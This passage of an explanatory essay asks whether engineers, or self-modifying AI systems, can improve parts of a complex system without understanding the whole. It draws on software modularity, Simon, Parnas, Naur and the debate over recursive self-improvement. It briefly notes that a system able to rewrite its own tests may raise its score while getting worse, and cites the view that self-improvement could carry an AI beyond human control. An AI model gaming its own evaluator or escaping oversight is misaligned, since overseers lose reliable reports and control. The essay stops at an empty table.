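# Whether one must understand a whole system to improve its parts

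## The claim, the objection it answers, and the terms needed

Most large engineered systems, such as operating systems, aircraft and banking software, are too complex for any one person to understand fully. Engineers still improve them all the time, usually by working on one part and leaving the rest alone. Design theory and software engineering both address when this works and what an engineer must know to do it. The question also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI systems now change their own code, and some people argue that no such system could understand itself well enough to do so.

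Suppose a programmer maintains a billing program of several million lines, written over twenty years by hundreds of people, many of whom have left. She measures the program and finds that one function, which sorts a customer's orders by date, takes up 30 percent of the running time. She reads the function and, without learning anything about the tax rules or the payment system, replaces its slow method with one that takes a third of the time. The function now needs 10 percent of the old running time instead of 30, so the whole program finishes in 80 percent of the time it used to take.

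Suppose, though, that the old function kept orders with the same date in the sequence in which they arrived. This behavior was never documented, but the code that prints invoices relies on it because someone noticed years ago that it always held. The new function doesn't preserve that sequence, so some invoices now list a refund above the purchase it refunds. Although the new function is faster and still sorts by date, it has made the billing program worse.

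A *part*, or module, is a piece of a system that one can name, bound and replace, in this case the sorting function. Its *contract* is the stated behaviour that other parts may rely on, which here is to take in orders and return the same orders sorted by date. Its *interface* is every way that it and the rest of the system affect each other, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The sequence of same-day orders is therefore part of the interface but not the contract. *Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part changes the behaviour of others. The muddled invoices are a *regression*, something that worked before a change and fails after it. The programmer's timing of the function is a *local measure*, a score for the part alone. A *whole-system measure* would score how well the program does the job the company uses it for, sending out correct bills on time.

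Understanding also comes in grades. *Knowledge of the part* means knowing how the function sorts. *Knowledge of the connections* means knowing which code calls the function, what that code passes to it, and what that code relies on afterwards. *Knowledge of the whole* means knowing how all the parts together produce the program's behaviour. The programmer knew the part but lacked one fact about the connections. She could have learned it from knowledge of the whole, but also by looking at each place that calls the function, or by running a test that reprints a thousand old invoices and compares them with the originals. The claim is that her situation is common, and that someone who knows the part and its connections, and can check the result, can improve a system without knowledge of the whole.

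### The objection from self-understanding

In debates about AI, the claim matters because, if true, it would allow a machine to modify itself. *Self-modification* is a system changing its own code, training process or goals, or building its successor. *Recursive self-improvement* is self-modification in which each improved version is better at making the next improvement. The distinction appears in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has discussed the subject since 2008. According to the entry, an agent that only improves itself makes steady gains, while one that improves its ability to improve makes larger gains at each step.

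The objection is that no mind can improve itself, because improving a mind requires understanding it and no mind can understand itself. The argument for the second premise is that a full account of a mind would have to fit inside that mind, along with everything else the mind contains, and there is no room. Human experience seems to support the objection too, since neuroscientists still cannot say which connections to alter to give someone a better memory.

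The argument about size is weaker than it looks. A program can read its own source code from a disk one page at a time, and programmers have long written short programs that print their own complete text, so storing a description is no obstacle. Understanding the description might be one, depending on which grade of understanding the objection requires. If "understand itself" means knowing the whole, the first step of the argument is doubtful, since the programmer improved the billing program without knowing the whole program. If it means knowing one part and its connections, the middle step is doubtful, since a system's size doesn't stop it from studying a small piece of itself.

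Some people who were not sceptics also held that a self-improving AI must understand itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term *seed AI* for an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. The definition in AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* requires such a system to understand "the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own programming". The entry also assumes that the program would start with minimal intelligence, so its understanding would have to grow as its intelligence did. The stated reason for requiring self-understanding is that a system that knows what its code is for can preserve that purpose while rewriting the code. This supports the requirement when goals must stay fixed through many rewrites, but it does not show that a system needs self-understanding to make one of its parts faster.

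Yudkowsky's own early work left room for growth without much understanding. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) contrasts caution in forecasting with caution in engineering. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer building the bridge assumes ten times as much. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would say that self-enhancement takes off only near human-level intelligence, but Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that self-modifying systems without general intelligence could begin an open-ended build-up of complexity. This was a safety assumption for designers, so it is poor evidence that such a build-up would happen, but it shows that the founding literature on seed AI did not treat the objection as decisive.

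The science fiction writer Ted Chiang brought the sceptical side to a wide audience in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argues against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, an undated AISafety.info overview of the dispute, reports that he puts AI in the same class as compilers, which can improve themselves only up to a point.

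A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. Suppose they add a method for producing faster instructions. When the old compiler translates the new compiler's source code, the result produces faster programs but is still slow itself, because the old compiler made it. The new compiler then translates its own source code, and this time the result is also fast. A third round produces the same program as the second, and progress stops until a person thinks of another method.

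The comparison supports Chiang's doubt about improvement without end. It also counts heavily against the objection from self-understanding, because a compiler understands nothing about itself and applies the same rules to its own code as to any other. An improver that works this way needs no concept of itself. The AI researcher François Chollet, the other sceptic whom AISafety.info names, argued in 2017 that recursively self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. His doubt is also about how fast a series of improvements can go, and it is compatible with a system making many useful changes to itself.

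### Ways around the need for self-understanding

In the 2015 LessWrong post *Self-improvement without self-modification*, Stuart Armstrong rejects the idea that an AI would need access to all of its own code to improve itself. According to AISafety.info's summary of the position, an AI could improve itself in many ways without this access, such as by modifying part of itself or creating sub-agents.

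In partial self-modification, the system changes one part of itself and leaves the rest as it was, including the part that makes the changes. The system is like a programmer editing a program, except that it is part of the program it edits. A sub-agent is a separate program that the system writes or starts to do a particular job. For example, an AI that is slow at searching legal documents could write a search tool and pass such requests to it. Together, the AI and the tool can do more than the AI could alone, although the AI's own code is unchanged. To write the tool, the AI must know how the tool connects to it, meaning what the tool should take in and return, but it does not have to know how its own reasoning works.

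How far partial self-modification can go depends a good deal on how the system is built. Brains are hard to alter safely, partly because evolution left no documentation and brain tissue is difficult to inspect. Rabbit brains baffle researchers in many of the same ways as human brains, which suggests that the difficulty has little to do with *self*-knowledge. An AI's makers could instead divide it into parts, label each with what it does and within what limits, and design every part to rely only on the other parts' labels. A few parts might be black boxes that nobody can explain, such as a neural network that learned to recognise speech. Such an AI could double the size of its memory store, or move to faster chips that meet the old specification, and try the change on a copy of itself first. It could even replace a black box with a better one if it had a way to test that the new one matches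 the label.

The weakness in this picture is that tests can miss subtle damage. If the larger memory store leads the AI to recall outdated facts slightly more often, the copy will still start up, pass its checks and seem to be an improvement. The muddled invoices were a similar fault, and the programmer could have missed them for months. Good documentation makes a change easier to plan, but it records only the dependencies that somebody knew about. The picture shows that a mind with well-separated parts could improve itself, but not that it would always notice when it had made itself worse.

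Current AI systems differ a lot from that well-documented machine. Developers produce them by training neural networks, and what a network does depends on its *weights*, the learned numbers inside it. There may be billions of weights, and none are labeled. According to LessWrong's entry, architectures that weren't designed for self-improvement, including neural networks, will probably have a harder time improving themselves. AISafety.info notes that some people go further and argue that the complexity and computing costs of such systems could make self-improvement infeasible or not worthwhile.

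AISafety.info answers that an AI could improve not only weights but also the code that defines the network's architecture and the code that collects its training data. One can add the *scaffold*, the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. People can read and edit all of these. This is a good answer, and such systems already exist. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a program that edited its own code and raised its score from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. But the answer leaves open how much anyone can gain by working around the weights without understanding them.

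### What the claim might mean

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing claims of very different strength. Someone who says that one can improve a system without understanding all of it may mean that *some* local improvements are possible, that *most* are, or that an *unlimited series* of them is.

A single example is enough to show that some improvements are possible without understanding the whole system. The sorting function is an example for systems that people change, and the compiler is one for systems that change themselves. The objection from self-understanding fails because its first step, that improving a thing requires understanding it, is false as a general rule.

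Whether most improvements can be made in this way depends on the system and on what one counts. A system might have a thousand parts, of which an engineer can safely change nine hundred one at a time, while the ten most valuable changes all involve the other hundred. Local changes could then improve most of the parts but would yield less than half of the available benefit. The proportion varies with how strongly the parts are coupled, so one has to examine each system to find it. The objection doesn't help to determine the proportion, because it would apply equally to a mind with cleanly separated parts and to a hopelessly tangled one.

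The objection has more force against an unlimited series of improvements, because local improvements can run out. Once the programmer has sped up every function she can in isolation, the next gain may require a new way of storing data, and so changes to the entire program at once. A system that reached this point in its own development and could not come to understand the whole would be stuck. Even then, the conclusion follows only if the system's understanding fails to keep pace with its complexity. An improved system might understand more than its predecessor did, rebuild itself from simpler parts, or become more tangled with every change. The objection gives no reason to expect one of these over the others.

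"Unlimited" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system scores 100 and its first improvement adds 10. If every later improvement also adds 10, the score after fifty steps is 600. If each improvement adds a tenth of the current score, so that a better system makes bigger improvements, the score after fifty steps is about 11,700. If each improvement adds half as much as the one before, the improvements never end, but the score never reaches 120. Chollet's argument is against accelerating growth, as in the second case, so someone could accept it and still believe that improvements will continue forever.

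Evidence about which pattern to expect is thin. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* proposes that returns diminish at each level on which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its master algorithm, but that gains on around thirty sublevels could multiply. A 10% gain on each of thirty sublevels would produce roughly a seventeenfold improvement. This figure assumes that a gain on one level doesn't reduce the gains on others, which would not hold if the levels were strongly coupled. According to the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), self-improving agents tend to get better for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well its users measure improvement. A plateau caused by poor measurement is not evidence that the system failed to understand itself.

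Human history is a precedent of sorts. LessWrong's entry says that people have made enormous progress over some fifty thousand years by handing down knowledge and infrastructure, while their brains stayed the same. It also predicts a ceiling for any species that never alters its brain, because new discoveries would eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. If that is right, a part that nobody can improve may eventually limit everything built around it, but only after a very long run of improvements.

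For many purposes, a long but finite series of improvements is enough. AISafety.info says the danger of self-improvement lies in modest, concrete gains that could take an AI beyond human control, and that infinite improvement is beside the point. Showing that improvement cannot continue without limit would therefore leave most of the practical questions about self-improving AI unresolved.

### What a person making a change must find out

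The programmer first has to judge whether she can change the sorting function on its own. That depends on whether the system is what the economist Herbert Simon called *nearly decomposable*, with strong interactions inside its parts and weak ones between them. She then has to decide whether knowing the function's contract is enough or whether she must read every line. After the change, she has to find out whether the billing program is better, which she cannot judge from the function's speed alone. If nobody can predict the effect, she needs to know whether she can safely try the change and undo it if it fails.

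A trained neural network raises a more basic difficulty than these, because it may be unclear whether its weights contain any parts that one could change separately. If a system modifies itself, one must also identify the *evaluator*, which is whatever determines whether the changed system counts as better, such as a test suite, a metric, a model or a person. The programmer who rewrites the sorting function doesn't change the invoice tests, but a system that can rewrite its own tests may raise its score while getting worse at its job.

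## How to tell whether a part can be changed on its own

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) presented near-decomposability as part of a broader account of complex systems. He described a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that aren't simple, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out what the whole will do. He wanted to explain why so many of these systems, from cells to companies, are made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts.

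Herbert Simon's well-known parable describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when the telephone rings and he puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora joins ten pieces into a stable subassembly, ten of these into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When the telephone interrupts him, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

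Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 pieces in a row without a call, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. If *p* is the chance of a call, a man who needs *n* pieces in a row must add ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p* pieces on average, including the ones he wastes. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million pieces per watch. Hora completes 111 subassemblies per watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each takes him 10.6 additions on average, for a total of about 1,170.

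Tempus therefore does about 2,000 times as much work as Hora. Simon's figure was 4,000 because his shortcut counted five pieces per attempt for Hora, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand pieces, Tempus would do only about one and a half times as much work.

The parable is about assembling watches rather than improving them, so it helps to explain how complex things come to exist but doesn't show that anyone can improve one part of them alone. Another of Simon's examples is more relevant to improvement. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations at random can expect to need 50 billion billion attempts. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts.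 The dials are separate objects in both safes, but only in the faulty one can he check one dial without getting the other nine right too. The programmer's timing of her function was a similar signal, but an unreliable one, since the function got faster and the invoices went wrong.

Simon returned to the subject forty years later in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (2002). He argued that organisms evolving by mutation and natural selection gain fitness much faster if most interactions occur within their parts rather than between them.

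### Strong and weak interactions

Simon explained near-decomposability with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The table gives invented rates of heat flow between cubicles, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference.

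| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers are all for cubicles in the same room, and the small ones are for cubicles in different rooms. Suppose every cubicle is at 20 degrees and someone quickly heats A1 to 28. Three hours later, both cubicles in room A are at 23.9 degrees and both in room B are at 20.1. After a week, room A is at 22.1 and room B at 21.9. Most of the added heat was still in room A after three hours, but within a week it had spread almost evenly through the building.

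Simon stated that in such systems, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Room B would end up at the same temperature if A1 and A2 had each received four degrees instead of A1 receiving all eight. Someone who looks after room B therefore needs only one thermometer reading from room A. In a nearly decomposable system, knowledge of the connections can replace knowledge of the whole because little of what happens inside one part affects the others.

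But the delay can mislead anyone who tests a change. After three hours, a tester would have found a difference of a tenth of a degree in room B and concluded that the change was local. Similarly, a software function that fails to release a little memory each time it runs can work perfectly for a week before the program crashes.

Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature. He explained this with the watchmaker argument, that systems with stable subassemblies are the ones that have had time to evolve. He also acknowledged that people may notice systems with separable parts because they can understand them, and overlook the rest. Even his examples had exceptions. In an economy, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. A program's data storage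 is often linked to most of its other parts in a similar way. Knowing that a system is nearly decomposable in general therefore doesn't show that a particular part can be changed on its own, because that part may be an exception.

### Choosing where to put the boundaries

People decide where one part of an engineered system ends and another begins, and they can decide badly. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas showed how much this choice matters by comparing two ways of dividing a program that makes a keyword index. The program takes lines of text, such as book titles, and produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. It then lists all the rotations alphabetically, so a reader can find "History of Rome" under "Rome" as well as "History".

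Parnas believed most programmers would give each step its own module. One module reads the lines into memory, one works out the rotations, one alphabetizes them and one prints the result, while a fifth runs the others in order. The modules share tables in memory, so everyone who writes one has to know exactly how those tables are laid out.

Parnas's alternative had a separate module for storing lines. Other modules could call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 40, but could not access the way it stored the text. The modules for rotating and alphabetizing were similar, and the rest of the program could not detect when they did their work. Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody would probably want to change and traced which modules each change would affect.

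| Decision that changes | Modules touched when each step is a module | Modules touched when each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | all | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | all | 1 |
| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of the rotations themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Alphabetizing the entire list before printing starts | at least 2 | 1 |

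He concluded that designers should begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then design each module to hide one of them from the other modules. This rule is now known as *information hiding*. He thought a flowchart was almost always the wrong starting point, partly because the order in which a program does things is likely to change.

Both divisions could produce exactly the same running program and differ only in the version that people read and edit. Whether a part can be changed on its own can therefore depend on how people have described the system as well as on how it runs. This means programmers can make a program easier to change without altering what it does. A trained neural network has no designed modules to start from.

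Parnas reached his counts by reasoning about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he chose the list of changes himself. A change he didn't list could also require altering several of his modules. If the index had to show a page number beside each title, someone would probably have to alter the modules that read, store, rotate and print the lines. Hiding a decision makes that decision easy to change, but it does little to help with changes the designer never thought of.

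He also found a mistake in his own design. The specification for his rotation module guaranteed a particular order of rotations, which the other modules did not need. This ruled out a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order, so that the alphabetizer would not have to sort them. The contract for the billing program's sorting function had the opposite fault, because it omitted a guarantee that the invoices depended on. An unnecessary guarantee is safer for users than a missing one, but it leaves less room to improve the part.

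Hiding would also slow the program by making it jump constantly between modules. Parnas proposed a tool that would copy short routines into the places that use them, as modern compilers commonly do.

### Measuring how far a change can reach

Nobody could trace every change by hand through a program with thousands of files. Engineers can instead use a *dependency matrix*, a table that records which modules rely directly on which others. Software can extract the matrix from the code, so nobody has to understand the program to make one. Suppose the billing program has six modules. An X means that the module in the row relies on the module in the column.

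| | Storage | Sorting | Tax | Invoices | Payments | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | | | | | | |
| **Sorting** | X | | | | | |
| **Tax** | | | | | | |
| **Invoices** | | X | X | | | |
| **Payments** | | | | X | | |
| **Reports** | | | | | X | |

Changes can travel along chains of dependencies. A change to storage can affect sorting, and through it invoices, then payments, then reports. Counting the changed module itself, a change to storage can reach five of the six modules, a change to sorting or tax four, a change to invoices three, a change to payments two, and a change to reports only one. The total is 19 out of a possible 36, which gives a *propagation cost* of 53 percent. This is the average share of the system that a change to one module could reach.

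Suppose payments relies on the invoices only to look up order numbers, and a programmer makes it look them up in storage instead. The matrix still has five X's, but a change to sorting or tax now stops at the invoices, and the propagation cost falls to 36 percent. Adding one dependency to the original program can raise the propagation cost by more than this repair lowers it. If storage began to rely on reports, perhaps to decide which old orders to archive, the chain would become a loop. A change to any module could then reach at least five of the six, and the propagation cost would be 86 percent.

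*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) uses this method to compare versions of the Linux operating system and the Mozilla web browser with similar numbers of source files. A change to an average file could affect about 17 percent of the files in the early version of Mozilla, compared with about 6 percent in Linux. After Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser to make it more modular, its figure fell below 3 percent.

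Volunteers in many places had written Linux, while Mozilla began as one company's commercial product, so the difference might reflect how the developers worked. But it might also reflect the very different jobs that an operating system and a browser do. The redesign is better evidence, because it changed the structure of a single product. Web browsing had not become six times simpler, so most of the original coupling must have come from how people had built the program. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak later applied a version of the method to a large sample of software releases.

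Propagation cost measures how far a change *could* spread. Most changes to storage would never disturb the reports, so the figure overstates the usual damage. It can also miss damage, because it includes only dependencies that appear in the code. The matrix for the billing program would have shown the programmer where to look, because it records that the invoices rely on sorting, but it would not have shown her that they rely on the sequence of same-day orders.

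### Connections missing from the matrix

The invoice problem is an example of *Hyrum's law*, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright. The law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, even those the contract doesn't promise. Wright had seen the simplest changes to Google's core libraries cause failures in distant systems.

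Other parts of a system can come to depend even on a part's speed. Suppose that every night a script starts the sorting function and at the same time starts copying the day's price list, which the invoices use. The old function was so slow that the copy always finished first. The new function meets every term of the contract, but it sometimes finishes before the copy does, and the invoices then go out with yesterday's prices.

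Hyrum's law also means that a part can become harder to change as more code uses it, even if nobody touches the part itself. If three functions call the sorting function, a programmer can read them all and see what they rely on, but she can't do that with four hundred, some of them in other companies' programs. Tests may uncover some of these hidden expectations, but they don't remove them. Designers can prevent a few by making unpromised behavior too erratic to rely on. The programming language Go, for instance, deliberately varies the order in which a loop visits the entries of a map, a kind of lookup table. The law is a rule of thumb from people who maintain unusually large systems, and nobody has established how many users are enough for it to apply.

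Two parts can also affect each other, even if neither uses the other, when both need the same memory, time or space. The new sorting function might be fast because it keeps a copy of every order in memory. If a colleague speeds up the tax module in the same way, each change may pass its own tests, but together they may use up the machine's memory at the end of the month.

Intel had this kind of trouble on a much larger scale with its Itanium processor. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2003) quotes a journalist's account of the project, which employed as many as 500 engineers and designers. The architects divided the chip into modules for separate groups to work on. When they first put the modules together on a plan, in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing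 as the engineers filled in the details. Managers solved the problem only by moving to a new manufacturing process that made every wire and transistor smaller.

The engineers then had to adjust the timing of the signals between modules. The slowest signals limit the speed of the whole chip, so the engineers looked for these and sped them up. Many of the adjustments upset the timing elsewhere, and a change to one module could force several hundred other people to change their work.

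One remedy is to make the shared resource part of the contract by giving each module a limit on its area, memory or running time. An engineer can then change a module freely as long as it stays within its limit. But somebody has to set the limits before anyone knows how much each module will need, and the growth of the Itanium's modules suggests how hard that is.

### When familiar parts fit together in new ways

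A company can know every part of its product well and still lose track of how the parts connect. To explain this, *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes *component knowledge*, how each part works, from *architectural knowledge*, how the parts fit together. Its simplest example is a company that makes large ceiling fans with hidden motors and decides to make a portable fan. The company can use the same kinds of blade, motor and controls, but everything is now smaller and the motor sits in the room next to the blade, so the engineers have to work out again how motor size, blade dimensions and airflow affect each other.

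Companies often store architectural knowledge in habits. The engineers who design the motor and the blade meet every week because those parts affect each other. The people who design the controls learn to ask about the motor's power but not what it is made of. These habits save a lot of time while the design stays the same, and people may eventually follow them without remembering why.

In the 1970s, a carmaker began using a new high-strength steel to make thinner, lighter hoods. Its engineers designed a hood by their traditional methods, and in tests it vibrated with the engine. These methods had always worked with the old steel, "although no one knew quite why". The company had designed good hoods without fully understanding them, which supports the claim that people can improve what they don't fully understand, but it couldn't predict which change would make its methods fail. On the podcast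 The Innovation Show, Baldwin and Clark describe a worse case, in which a small car, the Chevrolet Vega, shook until its fasteners sheared off because unwritten knowledge about how to pack components into big cars no longer applied.

Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips. An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, transferring the pattern to a light-sensitive coating. The basic technology stayed much the same from the 1960s to the 1980s, but the connections between components changed four times. The table shows which firm led each generation and how the previous leader fared. The figures are each firm's share of total inflation-adjusted sales of that type of aligner from 1962 to 1986.

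| Generation | Leading firm | Previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, under 1% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The figures for the second stepper are provisional because it was still new in 1986. Even so, no firm led two generations in a row, although most established firms invested heavily in the next generation.

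Kasper Instruments, which by 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners, shows how a firm could fail. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap between them. Both machines have a mechanism for setting the gap. In a contact aligner it only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner it must hold the mask at exactly the right height, and parallel to the wafer, during the exposure. Its accuracy then depends as much on how it fits with the other components as on its own design.

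Kasper slightly modified its existing gap mechanism and sold the machine as a proximity aligner. When customers complained of inaccurate patterns, the company blamed their wafer processing, which had been the usual cause with contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's rival machine and decided it was a copy of their own, because they hadn't learned to check the gap mechanism, which Canon had redesigned. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

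Perkin-Elmer's engineers later made a subtler mistake. They correctly forecast how the components of their own machine and the rival stepper would progress, but they misjudged the stepper's overall performance because they failed to see how much it would gain from new interactions among its improving components.

Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people and collected sales and development costs for every product in the industry, so their history is based on detailed evidence. Their explanation is less certain. They chose this industry partly because it had several examples of the pattern they had in mind, and Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several changes of management. *Architectural knowledge generation* (2019), a later study of how firms learn to connect components in new ways, found that Henderson and Clark's two kinds of knowledge could not be perfectly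 separated in practice.

New connections between parts often arise because one part was changed, for example in size or material. That part may have been separable for decades under the old conditions. Before relying on that record, an engineer should ask whether the change affects anything that used to stay constant, such as weight, heat, vibration or timing.

### Who has to understand the whole

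Someone can design a system's interfaces while knowing much less than the whole system, although a common view is that this person must understand all of it so that nobody else has to. In Parnas's index program, someone did have to settle every decision that affected more than one module before separate groups could start work. If each step were a module, these decisions would include the layout of the shared tables, which the groups would have to work out together because the speed of several modules depended on it. In Parnas's alternative, the decisions were mostly the names of functions and the kinds of data each function takes. Its designer had to know what each module should offer the others and which decisions might change, but not how each module would work.

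The Itanium's architects had the same role, and hundreds of people still had to redo their work. Ethiraj and Levinthal assume that good designs come more from evolution than from foresight. They point out that designing large interacting systems is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which nobody knows a fast general method, so a firm is unlikely to find the best way to divide a complex product. But an engineer only needs a division that is good enough, so it matters how serious a mistake would be.

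To find out, they simulated designers who had divided a system wrongly. In one example, the system's performance depends on eighteen yes-or-no decisions, which form three groups with strong interactions inside each. Some designers divided the decisions into too few modules and others into too many, and then they tried to improve each module through small changes. Those with too few modules made slow progress and tended to settle early on a poor design, while those with too many could fail to improve the system at all.

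Suppose one component works best when its setting matches its neighbor's, while the neighbor works best when the settings differ. If a different team controls each component, one team can always gain by switching, so the switching never ends. A single team could see the conflict and choose the better compromise. The simulation is much simpler than any real product, but it suggests that engineers should treat two pieces as one part when they are unsure whether the pieces interact. A little disturbance between modules was still useful in the simulation, because it kept the designers searching when they might otherwise have settled too soon.

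Firms also need to know how the parts connect after the original design is finished. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied control systems for aircraft engines and found that firms that combine many technologies need to know more than their own manufacturing requires. One reason is that the technologies develop at different speeds, so a component that improves quickly can get ahead of the ones around it. The other is that components affect each other unpredictably. A firm that bought a component and knew only the terms of its contract would struggle with either problem.

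No one person needs to have all this knowledge. Carliss Baldwin, whose book *Design Rules* is a standard work on modularity, has objected to readers who imagine a central designer dictating rules to everyone else. In a talk, *Designing governance, ecosystems and interorganizational relationships for creating value and innovation*, she said this idea cannot explain systems such as Google's Android, where many designers work in different organizations. Each designer may understand only the connections near their own part, which can work as long as every important connection is somebody's responsibility. GCA, the aligner company that lost its lead to Nikon, didn't meet this condition. Its engineers worked in groups by component and could push each component to its limits, but few had the job of understanding how Nikon had joined the optical system to the rest of its machine.

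The billing program is in a worse position than GCA, because many of the people who designed its interfaces have left. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought a program consisted chiefly of its programmers' understanding of it, so he would have said that much of the program left with them. The programmer can recover some of that understanding for the one function she wants to change by using the matrix to find the code that calls it and checking what else runs on the same machine at the same time. But the code that prints the invoices may depend on the sequence in which it receives the orders, with no comment or test to show this.

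## How much must be known about the part itself

Suppose the programmer has found every piece of code that calls the sorting function. She still has to decide how much to learn about the function itself before replacing it. One answer is that she needs only its contract and a good set of tests. Information hiding lets other programmers use a module without knowing how it works, so perhaps someone can also replace a module without reading the old code, by writing new code to the same contract and running the tests.

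Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. People who lack this understanding can still edit the code, but he thought they gradually ruin it.

### Naur's argument

Naur called this understanding a *theory*, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the billing program could say which fact about the business each piece of code deals with, why the code is written the way it is, and how best to add something new.

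Suppose the company starts to sell gift cards. A programmer with the theory might notice that a gift card behaves like a refund the customer hasn't spent yet, and handle it with the existing code for credit balances. A programmer without it might add a special case in each of five places. Both versions would bill customers correctly, but the second would be harder to change later. Naur thought that nobody could write down rules for noticing such similarities, any more than for recognizing a face. He concluded that documentation can never fully replace the theory.

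His main example is a compiler that worked very well. Programmers in group A had written it, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. But A found that several of B's main proposals for adding the new features made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that were discussed at length in the documentation. B's patches would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

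Group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers then took it over without help from group A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it useless.

The story is good evidence that capable, motivated people can read full documentation and still miss the point of a design. It doesn't show that B's patches would have produced a faulty compiler, and Naur accepted that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly. The later decay is weaker evidence, because nobody maintained a second copy with A's help for comparison, and A's own changes might have led to the same decay. Naur complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but his own view rested on this case and one other, a 200,000-line system for monitoring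 factories. Programmers who had worked on that system since its design could easily solve problems that people with only the documentation and some training could not.

Group B was also trying to add something new, which is harder than replacing the inside of a part. The new sorting function only has to do what the old one did, whereas B had to decide where new behavior belonged. Naur's account hardly allows for this difference, because he held that a theory has no natural division into parts. Yet B managed with a few timely answers from people who knew the design, without learning everything A knew.

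Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought a new team couldn't rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised it to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. By this standard the billing program is nearly dead, but the company still needs correct bills every month and can't stop to rewrite several million lines.

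### Changing code that nobody understands

Michael Feathers wrote *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) for programmers in this position. *Legacy Change Algorithm* sets out his procedure. The programmer first finds the code that needs to change and a nearby point where a test can detect the effects, then breaks any dependencies that hinder testing, writes the tests, and only then makes the change.

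Breaking dependencies is often the awkward step. If a function charges a customer's card, a programmer won't want to run it repeatedly in tests. She therefore looks for a *seam*, a place where she can change what the program does without editing the code there. She might move the line that charges the card into its own method, then have the test substitute a fake version. But she has to edit the code before she has any tests to catch her mistakes, so these first edits should be as small and mechanical as possible.

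Feathers calls a test that records what code does now a *characterization test*. To write one, the programmer calls the function from a test and states a result she knows is wrong. The test fails, and the failure message shows what the function returned. She copies that into the test as the expected result and repeats the process with other inputs. She doesn't need to know what the function is supposed to do. The recorded behavior may be a mistake, as *empirical characterization testing* (2025) points out, but other code may rely on it.

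For the sorting function, four such tests might record the following.

| Orders given to the old function | Orders it returned |
|---|---|
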